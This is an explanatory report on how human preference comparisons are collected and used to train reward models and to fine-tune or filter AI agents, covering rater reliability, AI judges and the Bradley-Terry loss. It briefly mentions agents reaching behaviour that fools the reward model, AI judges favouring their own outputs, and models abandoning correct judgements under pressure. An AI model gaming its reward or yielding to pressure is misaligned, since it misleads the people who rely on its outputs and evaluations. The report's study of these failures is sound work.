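# Human preference data for fine-tuning and filtering AI agents before deployment

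## What preference data is and what it is meant to do

Human preference data is a record of people's judgements about which of two AI behaviours is better. Developers use it to train AI systems and to screen what those systems produce before release. A single entry can concern something trivial. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which someone asks a chatbot for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other starts with mayonnaise and mustard, then moves on to the claim that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". The rater was instructed to choose the more helpful answer and picked the second one.

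That click, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is a comparison, a record of one person's judgement that one of two behaviours is better. The person, called a rater, may be a hired worker or an ordinary user. Many people would have chosen the other answer about the beef patties, but a bare comparison doesn't record how sure the rater was or why they chose as they did. A developer who collects tens of thousands of comparisons hopes that the odd ones will average out and the rest will give a usable picture of what people want.

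### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, which somebody has to supply. This is easy for some tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and nothing otherwise. He then prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No formula settles that, and nobody can write one for "good behaviour" in general either. The lack of a formula matters less where a computer can check the result, as it can for a sum or a program with tests. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that people want creativity, pace and plot from an engaging story, and no automatic check covers those qualities.

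Developers also pay people to write example answers and train the system to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. But each demonstration needs someone with the time and skill to do the task well, whereas a comparison needs only someone who can tell which of two attempts is better. Lambert says a core reason preference data works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This is more likely to hold for recipes and poems than for a long legal argument with one subtle error. Collecting the data is still expensive, and he puts the cost of a serious effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

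Each comparison also includes a behaviour to avoid, which demonstrations lack. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters either by imitation or on preferences, then tested how accurately each kind picked out the better option. The preference-trained models did much better on tasks where quality comes in many degrees, such as summarising, but the two kinds were about level on pass-or-fail tasks, such as whether a piece of code works. The test measured how well the models recognised good work, not how well they produced it, but it suggests that comparisons are worth collecting mainly where quality varies by degree.

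A comparison shows only that one answer is better than another, which is easy to forget when the data labels the better one "chosen". The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their raters include a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The other names England but gives the right date and city. According to the instructions, raters should rank the Spain answer higher because the user asked about the winner, so the preferred answer contains two errors and the rejected one contains one. Training on such a pair moves a system towards the preferred answer but doesn't ensure that what it learns is correct.

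### Changing the agent and rejecting what it does

In this report, an agent is any trained system whose behaviour developers are shaping or screening, such as a chatbot, a game player, or a program that carries out long tasks on a computer. For the last two, people often compare trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one episode or task.

Raters can compare thousands of behaviours, but an agent in use will produce millions. Developers therefore usually train a second system, the reward model, on the raters' comparisons. It gives each behaviour a score that predicts which behaviours raters would prefer, and its only information about quality comes from those comparisons.

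Developers can use preference data for fine-tuning and for filtering. Fine-tuning trains the agent further so that it becomes more likely to behave in the preferred way. When this training pushes the agent to earn high scores from a reward model, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Filtering leaves the agent unchanged and uses the data to select or reject single outputs, training examples or whole agents.

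A hypothetical example shows how fine-tuning and filtering differ. Suppose a chatbot insults the user in 100 of every 1,000 answers. Fine-tuning that works well might reduce this to 20 by making the chatbot less prone to insults. A filter might instead block 80 of the insulting answers and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so that 20 of the 875 answers that get through, or 2.3%, are insulting. Users see insults at nearly the same rate in both cases. But while the filter is on, 125 of every 1,000 requests need a second attempt or go unanswered, and if someone switches it off, the rate returns to 10%. Fine-tuning can't be switched off this way, but because it acts on the whole system, it may also have changed answers that nobody objected to.

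Filtering and fine-tuning overlap in practice. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic RLHF technique, developers use a reward model to filter candidate answers, then fine-tune the agent to imitate those that remain. Askell and colleagues write that preference models can serve as filters, or "more powerfully" as the target of reinforcement learning. A filter can only choose among things the agent already does, while training can make rare behaviour common. This is a risk as well as an advantage, because the behaviour may merely fool the reward model.

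A developer who trains several versions of an agent and ships one rejects all the others, and task scores may be a poor guide to that choice. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), a DeepMind-funded study, people played a cooking video game with a series of agents in one-minute episodes, and after every two episodes they reported which partner they preferred. Two types of agent delivered similar numbers of dishes, with no significant difference, yet players clearly preferred one of them. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) makes the more general point that people may strongly favour one of two agents whose measured performance is similar.

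The cooking study also proposes using preference data to "fine-tune and filter trained agents before deployment", because its method does not guarantee that an agent will fit the "preferences, intentions, or welfare" of the people it works with. Misalignment is this kind of gap between what an agent does or aims at and what the people concerned want or value. Preferences, intentions and welfare can differ: a student, for example, may prefer praise for an essay, intend to improve it, and be best served by blunt criticism. Askell and colleagues use a more practical standard and count an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, though they concede that all three are partly subjective and that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define the criteria.

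### From a click to an aligned agent

Between the rater's click and an agent that does what people value lies a series of assumptions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, number several that the field inherited from economics and control theory, among them that human preferences exist, that someone can measure all of them, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. For a single comparison the chain runs like this:

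1. The rater has a preference. This fails when she has none, or cannot get at it, and clicks anyway.
2. The question captures the preference. This fails when the wording, the layout or plain hurry turns the click into an answer to some other question.
3. The reward model generalises from the clicks to behaviour that nobody compared. This fails when it has latched on to something that merely tended to accompany the preferred answers, such as length.
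4. Training follows the reward model to behaviour that really is better. This fails when the agent arrives at behaviour that scores high and is bad.
5. The preferences stand for what people value. This fails when raters differ from the people the agent will affect, or when they click for things they would not endorse on reflection.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences and probably cannot express them completely on broad matters. Lambert and colleagues report that some behavioural economists go further, arguing that preferences may be less a fact about what people value than a device researchers use to capture habits, norms and duties indirectly. Developers can train a chatbot without settling that dispute, but a rater's sincere choice may not reflect a preference that existed before the question.

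There is some direct evidence on whether asking raters to compare two answers captures their preferences. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from an older Anthropic dataset and had raters uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what each person read. Raters often decided before reaching the end, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is not unusual, since Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their own raters on the original dataset. The figure does not separate carelessness from differences of taste or from pairs whose answers were about equally good. Skimming alone does not explain the disagreement, since raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who did not.

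The effect of such errors depends less on how many there are than on whether they favour the same kind of answer. Suppose raters click against their own considered view in one comparison out of five. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out with enough data, though a reward model that captured the considered view perfectly would match only 80% of the clicks. If the errors all favour, say, the more confident-sounding answer, a reward model can match every click and still be wrong by the raters' considered view a fifth of the time. The second model looks better on agreement with clicks, which developers can readily measure.

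Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide training, but project managers or the client who ordered the data often decide which values to prioritise. A rater who follows her instructions faithfully may therefore be recording someone else's preferences.

### A short history

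Most of these methods are older than computers. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted a numerical scale for things that no instrument could measure, such as handwriting specimens, children's drawings and opinions on public issues. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a judge shown the same pair twice may answer differently. Thurstone assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies around a usual level from one occasion to the next. The weaker of two specimens will then win often if they are close together on the scale and seldom if they are far apart, so the share of wins measures the distance between them.

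In the simplest version of his law, every specimen's impression varies by the same amount, and that amount is the unit of the scale. The distance between two specimens is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which the observed share of wins falls. A specimen that wins half the time is at distance zero. One that wins 76% of the time has $x_{12} \approx 0.71$ and sits one unit higher. Thurstone thought it fairly safe to pool the judgements of a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against some feature of the specimens. The same proviso hangs over preference data now.

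The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model in 1928 for rating chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the subject then received mostly little attention for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is now named, independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose. Statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and college sports. It is also the usual starting point for turning comparisons of AI behaviour into a reward model.

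That work measured things that already existed. Later, researchers began using human judgement to change the thing being judged. In TAMER, a system from 2008, people scored an agent's actions as it took them, and the agent used a reward model learned from those scores to help choose its actions. COACH, another early method that Lambert describes, used people's positive and negative feedback to adjust the agent's estimate of how much better an action was than its usual ones. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced scores with comparisons between short clips of behaviour, in Atari games and simulated robotics. From 2019 researchers applied the approach to language models, first for tasks such as summarising and then, with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, for following instructions in general. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods.

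Human comparisons are no longer the only source of feedback for training. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers now train heavily on the result of the check. Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest systems is unknown. Even so, the collection of human comparisons has grown. Thurstone's law originally applied to a single observer judging the same pairs repeatedly, while the dataset of Wang and colleagues holds more than 40,000 comparisons and involved over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The dataset is unusual mainly because it is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

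## Collecting comparisons from people

The developer first has to choose the prompts or situations that the agent will respond to. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six AI development projects and found two different approaches among the early ones. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took about 41,000 prompts from its customers and 10,000 from hired raters, after removing duplicates and personal details. Anthropic let its raters chat with the model about anything they liked. In a separate project, it had them try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two.

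Customers' requests resemble the work the agent will actually do, but they may include too few of the dangerous requests that a safety team needs. Raters who try to provoke the agent supply those, but they also fill the dataset with unusual conversations. Raters who write their own prompts may also favour answers that agree with them, though Lambert treats this as unsettled in *Preference Data*. Someone else could judge the answers, but that makes long conversations impractical because they have to continue in real time.

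### Which behaviours to compare

Lambert advises drawing both behaviours in a comparison from the agent in training or a close relative, because models differ in their habits. Such data, which developers call on-policy, becomes outdated as the agent changes, so a developer can't rely on data bought a year earlier. Wang and colleagues collected answers from 17 models and paired answers from two different models each time, because they were not training one particular agent.

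The two behaviours also have to differ in some way that raters care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper describing Meta's large 2025 dataset *Community Alignment*, tests this. Answers that the researchers drew independently were so alike that training on them could barely teach a model to favour, say, traditional over secular values. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on these beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of head-to-head tests, up from about half with the independent answers. The jointly written answers even worked better than answers drawn separately from 21 models. An AI judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so people might notice less of a change, but the judge was the same for every sampling method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares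 methods for choosing which two answers to each prompt to label.

If the agent builds something, raters need to try the result. A game can compile and still freeze between scenes, and someone reading the code might easily miss this. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons of websites built by coding agents. The votes came from Arena, where users give a request to two models whose names are hidden and choose the better result. The researchers kept only votes from people who had used the sites for one to ten minutes.

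### Who rates, and what they are asked

Crowd workers are the quickest raters to recruit. Anthropic's public 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF, came from only 115 people, whom the company chose mainly because they were prolific. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how often they agreed with the developers. This screening removes careless raters, but also careful ones who don't share the developers' taste.

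Experts cost more but are necessary when a layperson can't tell which answer is better. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a smaller project with 16 raters, who compared long research reports written by agents. Each rater had to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels before starting.

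Unlike hired raters, ordinary users know what they wanted when they asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the user. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. A stranger would have had trouble guessing when the personal details were welcome. But users aren't trained to compare answers, and their requests cover only what they happen to need that day.

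Preference labels depend as much on the question as on who answers it. Anthropic mostly left its raters to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair could get opposite labels at the two stages. Narrower questions leave less room for interpretation. Wang and colleagues, for instance, asked raters of code to check whether it had enough comments. But somebody then has to decide how much weight to give comments relative to speed or correctness.

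### The form of the answer

A binary choice is the simplest format, and most reward models use only the winner. But it leaves out the strength of the preference, which is informative. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 34 of 46 pairs (74%) where they had called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". These samples are small, but 59% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. In 2022, Anthropic recorded the strength of each preference, then discarded the weakest ones and treated the rest as equal.

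Ranking several answers at once gets more comparisons out of each reading. OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. Those 36 pairs are correlated, because a rater who misreads one answer may spoil all eight pairs that contain it. Community Alignment asked raters to pick the best of four, which takes less effort and gives three comparisons. Developers can also have raters score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and build pairs from the scores.

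Developers disagree about how to handle ties. In the memory study, 148 of the 821 usable judgements (18%) were "about the same". OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped them before training, so it paid for judgements it did not use to train the reward model. The research-report project forbids ties and settles doubtful cases by a majority vote of at least three raters. But if three raters can't see any difference and each picks at random, they will still all agree one time in four, and the pair will look like a clear win.

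Being unable to judge an answer is different from finding two answers equally good. Wang and colleagues gave their raters a "neither response is valid" option and removed any pair for which at least one rater chose it.

### Size and cost

The datasets differ enormously in how many people stand behind the labels.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Evidence on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | Researchers matched raters 63% of the time |
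| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | 40,476 | over 6,400 | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after removing outliers |
| Community Alignment, 2025 (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts |
| Personal memory, 2026 (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 821 | 87 | Same side chosen after three days in 68% of 75 repeats |
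| Arena websites, 2026 (Chi and colleagues) | 6,858 | Arena users | AI judges matched users 66–69% of the time |

The memory study paid $14 an hour for a half-hour task with up to 15 pairs, or about 47 cents a comparison for someone who finished them all. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Lambert estimates that even a small commercial contract costs around $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers usually discard more of the early batches, while raters are still learning the instructions, and hope to see the agent improve by the fourth or fifth week. Teams that need mathematicians or programmers have to book them weeks ahead. The largest developers mostly keep secret how much they now spend and how many comparisons they collect. Chalkidis found that OpenAI published nothing on how it hired raters for GPT-4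 or later models.

### What an agreement rate can show

*TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs and compares this with a range of 60–75%. Such a figure doesn't directly measure the quality of the data, because converting agreement into accuracy requires assumptions that heavily affect the result.

Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

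$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

for raters who do better than chance. If they agree 73% of the time, $p = (1+\sqrt{0.46})/2 \approx 0.84$. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

Two raters who disagree on more than a quarter of pairs may each be right 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%, and five would cut it to about 3%. Whether the extra votes are worth buying depends on the budget, since collecting three votes per pair means labeling a third as many pairs for the same money.

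But voting can help much less when raters have the same 73% accuracy. They might all be right on the easy 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%, or they might all be wrong on the same 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest.

| What lies behind 73% agreement | One rater right | Majority of three right | Very large panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 84% | 93% | nearly 100% |
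| 46% of pairs obvious, pure guessing on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Shared mistake on 10% of pairs, independent errors elsewhere | 73% | 82% | 90% |

With only two raters per pair, a developer can't tell these situations apart. Ten raters per pair would help to separate the first two. In the first, votes would split roughly eight to two on every pair, while in the second they would be unanimous on some pairs and close to even on others. The developer can't detect the shared mistake from votes alone, because raters agree on a pair they all get wrong just as they do on an easy one.

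Developers can also raise an agreement rate without improving anybody's judgement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three closest to each other and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. They then measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, counts large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.89, but it covers only the labels they kept, so it isn't comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF. The filter probably removes careless answers, but it may also remove pairs that people judge differently because their values differ.

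### Answers that may not be preferences

Raters sometimes report their preferences badly, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some raters have no preference to report. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people will answer political questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets of scores. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, one person scored the same greeting ("Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and made one up on the spot in 14. These are their own judgments, and because they selected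 the cases for being inconsistent, the numbers don't measure how common such answers are.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which US raters scored how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

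There are good reasons to be cautious about the 18.6%. To imitate the small panels that developers use, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, but drawing from only the less consistent half also flipped 11. Some of the flips may therefore come from splitting the pool, whichever half is used. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how widely a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, with how widely they vary across random selections of her scores. Someone who gives every prompt about harm to children a 95 counts as consistent, while someone who separates mild prompts from appalling ones may not. That alone could make consistent raters look stricter. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether removing inconsistent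 raters produces a better reward model.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold to a choice they have just made. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked the rater to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

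Raters failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer in its place, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

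The swap came after the click, so an ordinary project would have stored the original choice, and the 91% is not the share of labels that are wrong. Some raters had also noticed more than they said; 40% showed some form of awareness, and nine described the trick afterwards without having objected to a single swap. Several of the projects above ask raters to explain their choices, partly as a check on quality. The experiment undermines that check, because people can write a sensible defence of an answer they rejected a moment earlier.

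Working conditions might also affect what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress, for example after hours of reading about abuse or suicide, may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of judgements come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall rate of choosing that answer then rises by 3 percentage points (0.20 × 0.15), and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this bias.

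Raters who share conditions also provide less independent information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. A standard survey formula divides the total by $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among preference raters, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, a related but different job.

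Their audit would look for preferences that drift during a session, change with the recent share of distressing prompts, or shift for many raters at once when a vendor changes its rules. Outsiders rarely have the records for this, so the planned pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model from successive training stages and measure how quickly and strongly the answers offer comfort. The paper has no results yet, and the pilot could only show that the measurements work, because differences between the versions might have many causes besides tired raters.

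### Repeats, rewordings and reversed pairs

Unreliable answers are easier to catch during collection than afterwards. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three checks that developers can build into the task.

1. **Repeat some items.** Each rater sees 5–8% of her items again, preferably in another session and at least 20 items later. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.
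2. **Reword the question.** "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should get the same answer. "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair rewording of "Is this response accurate?", because it adds a requirement. Different raters can see different versions, or the same rater can see both some days apart.
3. **Reverse the order.** The rater sees the same two answers with their positions exchanged. If she keeps choosing the one on the left, she is responding to the layout.

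Repeating comparisons to check consistency works best when each person rates many items. Ghafouri and colleagues say it takes 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one rater's consistency. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so repeating 5% would give about three per person. That is enough to estimate the consistency of the whole dataset, but too few to justify dismissing a rater. Averages can also hide individual raters' biases. Wang and colleagues report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so their raters as a group hardly favoured either position, though some might still favour the left and others the right.

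The remedy depends on which check fails. If raters score greetings erratically, the developer should probably drop the greetings rather than the raters. If the answer changes with the wording, the question needs rewriting. None of the three checks will catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "sympathetic", or who always believes a polished but false answer. To find misunderstandings like the first, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the instructions. They recommend this only for important datasets, as part of a fuller validation that roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

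### When an AI judge does the labelling

A developer can avoid much of this work by asking another AI model which answer is better. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a set of principles and a model applies them to produce the training data. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic saw an advantage in stating values explicitly instead of letting them emerge from thousands of clicks. An AI judge is also cheap, can relabel everything when the instructions change, and spares people from reading disturbing material.

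Many training sets now mix human and AI judgements. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one open collection of nearly 800,000 pairs. About 273,000 come from datasets based on human judgements and about 362,000 from datasets that GPT-4 labelled. Most of the rest are reasoning tasks arranged as trees of better and worse steps. A model trained on such a collection learns GPT-4's preferences at least as much as people's.

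How closely an AI judge matches people depends on the task. *TaP* reports agreement of around 80% to 90%. For the Arena websites, the best AI judge reached 69%, and only after a second agent had clicked through the sites for it. For answers that drew on users' own memories, a judge matched clear preferences 60% of the time, and AI judges chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. Human inconsistency can't explain the whole gap, because users repeated their own clear preferences 74% of the time.

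AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three leading models each agreed with people about 70% of the time but with one another about 80% of the time. If their disagreements with the human labels were independent, two judges would agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Noise in the human labels accounts for some of the difference, but a vote among such judges will correct much less than a vote among independent ones. All three also favoured whichever answer came second, and one picked it more than 60% of the time. Running every pair in both orders, as Chi and colleagues do, evens out this bias, but it doesn't correct GPT-4's known tendency to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

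AI judges can also have the problem Wu found in people. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected him, but the models could see their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed it, one model went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 52%. The models gave in far more often when Wu simply urged them to reconsider, with the median model giving in 91% of the time. A judge that labels each pair in a fresh request never faces this pressure, but if a developer asks it to double-check a surprising label, it may change the label only because it was asked.

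A sensible compromise is to let AI judges label the clear cases and send the rest to people. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports a small test of this, with 100 pairs of corrected sentences and four human raters. The AI judges' label matched the human consensus 77% of the time when all three judges agreed and 58% of the time when they split two to one. Disagreement among the judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should look, but people still need to check some of the unanimous labels, since nearly a quarter of those disagreed with the human consensus.

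Labelling at scale can also hide ordinary software errors. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, the largest GPT-4-labelled set in the open collection above, had a scoring bug. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

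## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

A reward model has to score any behaviour, including the many behaviours that no rater has seen. Most developers start from the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to the choices that raters make. If behaviour A has the score $r_A$ and behaviour B has the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

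where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive this formula from assumptions much like Thurstone's. The score is the usual level of the rater's impression, and the impression varies around that level. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a bell curve. If it instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

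The formula requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A has to beat C about 83% of the time. If raters instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and the best fit gives all three the same score.

### The loss and one update

Developers fit the scores by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so they take the logarithm of each one, reverse its sign and average the results. Each comparison then contributes a loss of

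$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

which is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the rater's choice and grows as the prediction gets worse.

If answer A currently scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers A. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if she chooses A and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if she chooses B.

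Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if she chose B. If one step moved the scores by exactly these amounts, a vote for A would change them to 1.51 and 0.09 and raise the predicted probability of a vote for A to 81%. A vote for B would change them to 0.51 and 1.09 and lower that probability to 36%. Real steps are much smaller, and they change the network's weights rather than the two scores directly, so the scores of other answers move too. This lets the model generalise to answers that nobody compared, but it also lets a mistaken label affect their scores.

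### Why only differences count

If a developer adds 10 to every score, the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. Zeng and colleagues note that the comparisons therefore don't determine a unique set of scores unless the developer fixes the score of some reference answer.

For chatbots, the scores are even less constrained, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. The developer could add 10 to the score of every goldfish poem, leave the scores of beef patty recipes unchanged, and fit the data equally well. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. The developer can reasonably choose the highest-scoring of several answers to one request, but the comparisons don't justify rejecting every answer that scores below 2 regardless of the request.

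### Allowing for flipped labels

The standard loss has the largest gradient on the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability, and some of these labels are misclicks. If the model scores A 4 points above B and the rater clicks B, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a probability $\varepsilon$ that something flipped the label after the rater formed her preference. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice, the probability of seeing that label becomes

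$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient from the surprising click drops from 0.98 to 0.12. Some earlier methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are. If the estimate rises above one half, training moves towards the answer the rater rejected.

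This approach works only if surprising labels are mistakes, because the formula also discounts sincere but unusual preferences.

Flipped labels may also do more damage than a reward model's accuracy shows. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but Xu and colleagues cite another study in which a 10% increase in flips cut the trained agent's win rate by 30%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a developer shouldn't conclude from steady accuracy that the labels are good enough.

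### Models that score and models that write

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The developer replaces that layer with one that produces a single number after the network has processed the prompt and the answer, then trains the whole network on the comparisons.

A reward model's performance depends heavily on the language model it starts from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from several open language models and two collections of preference data. On mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters outperformed those built on Llama models ten times the size, apparently because the Qwen model was already good at mathematics. Training on both collections worked better than training on either alone.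 The researchers also questioned the custom of going through the data only once, which developers adopted to stop the model from memorising labels. Eight of their 18 best models had gone through the data twice.

A score alone does not show why one answer beat another. Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out a judgement before giving a score or a choice. An example in *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, describes a model that first drafts criteria for the case at hand and then justifies its verdict step by step. Writing a judgement takes more computing time than producing one number, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) proposes doing so only when the model is uncertain.

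Generative models do best where checking an answer takes several steps. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long answers, most score-only models got only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, and the generative models did better. But most of the top performers overall were score-only models.

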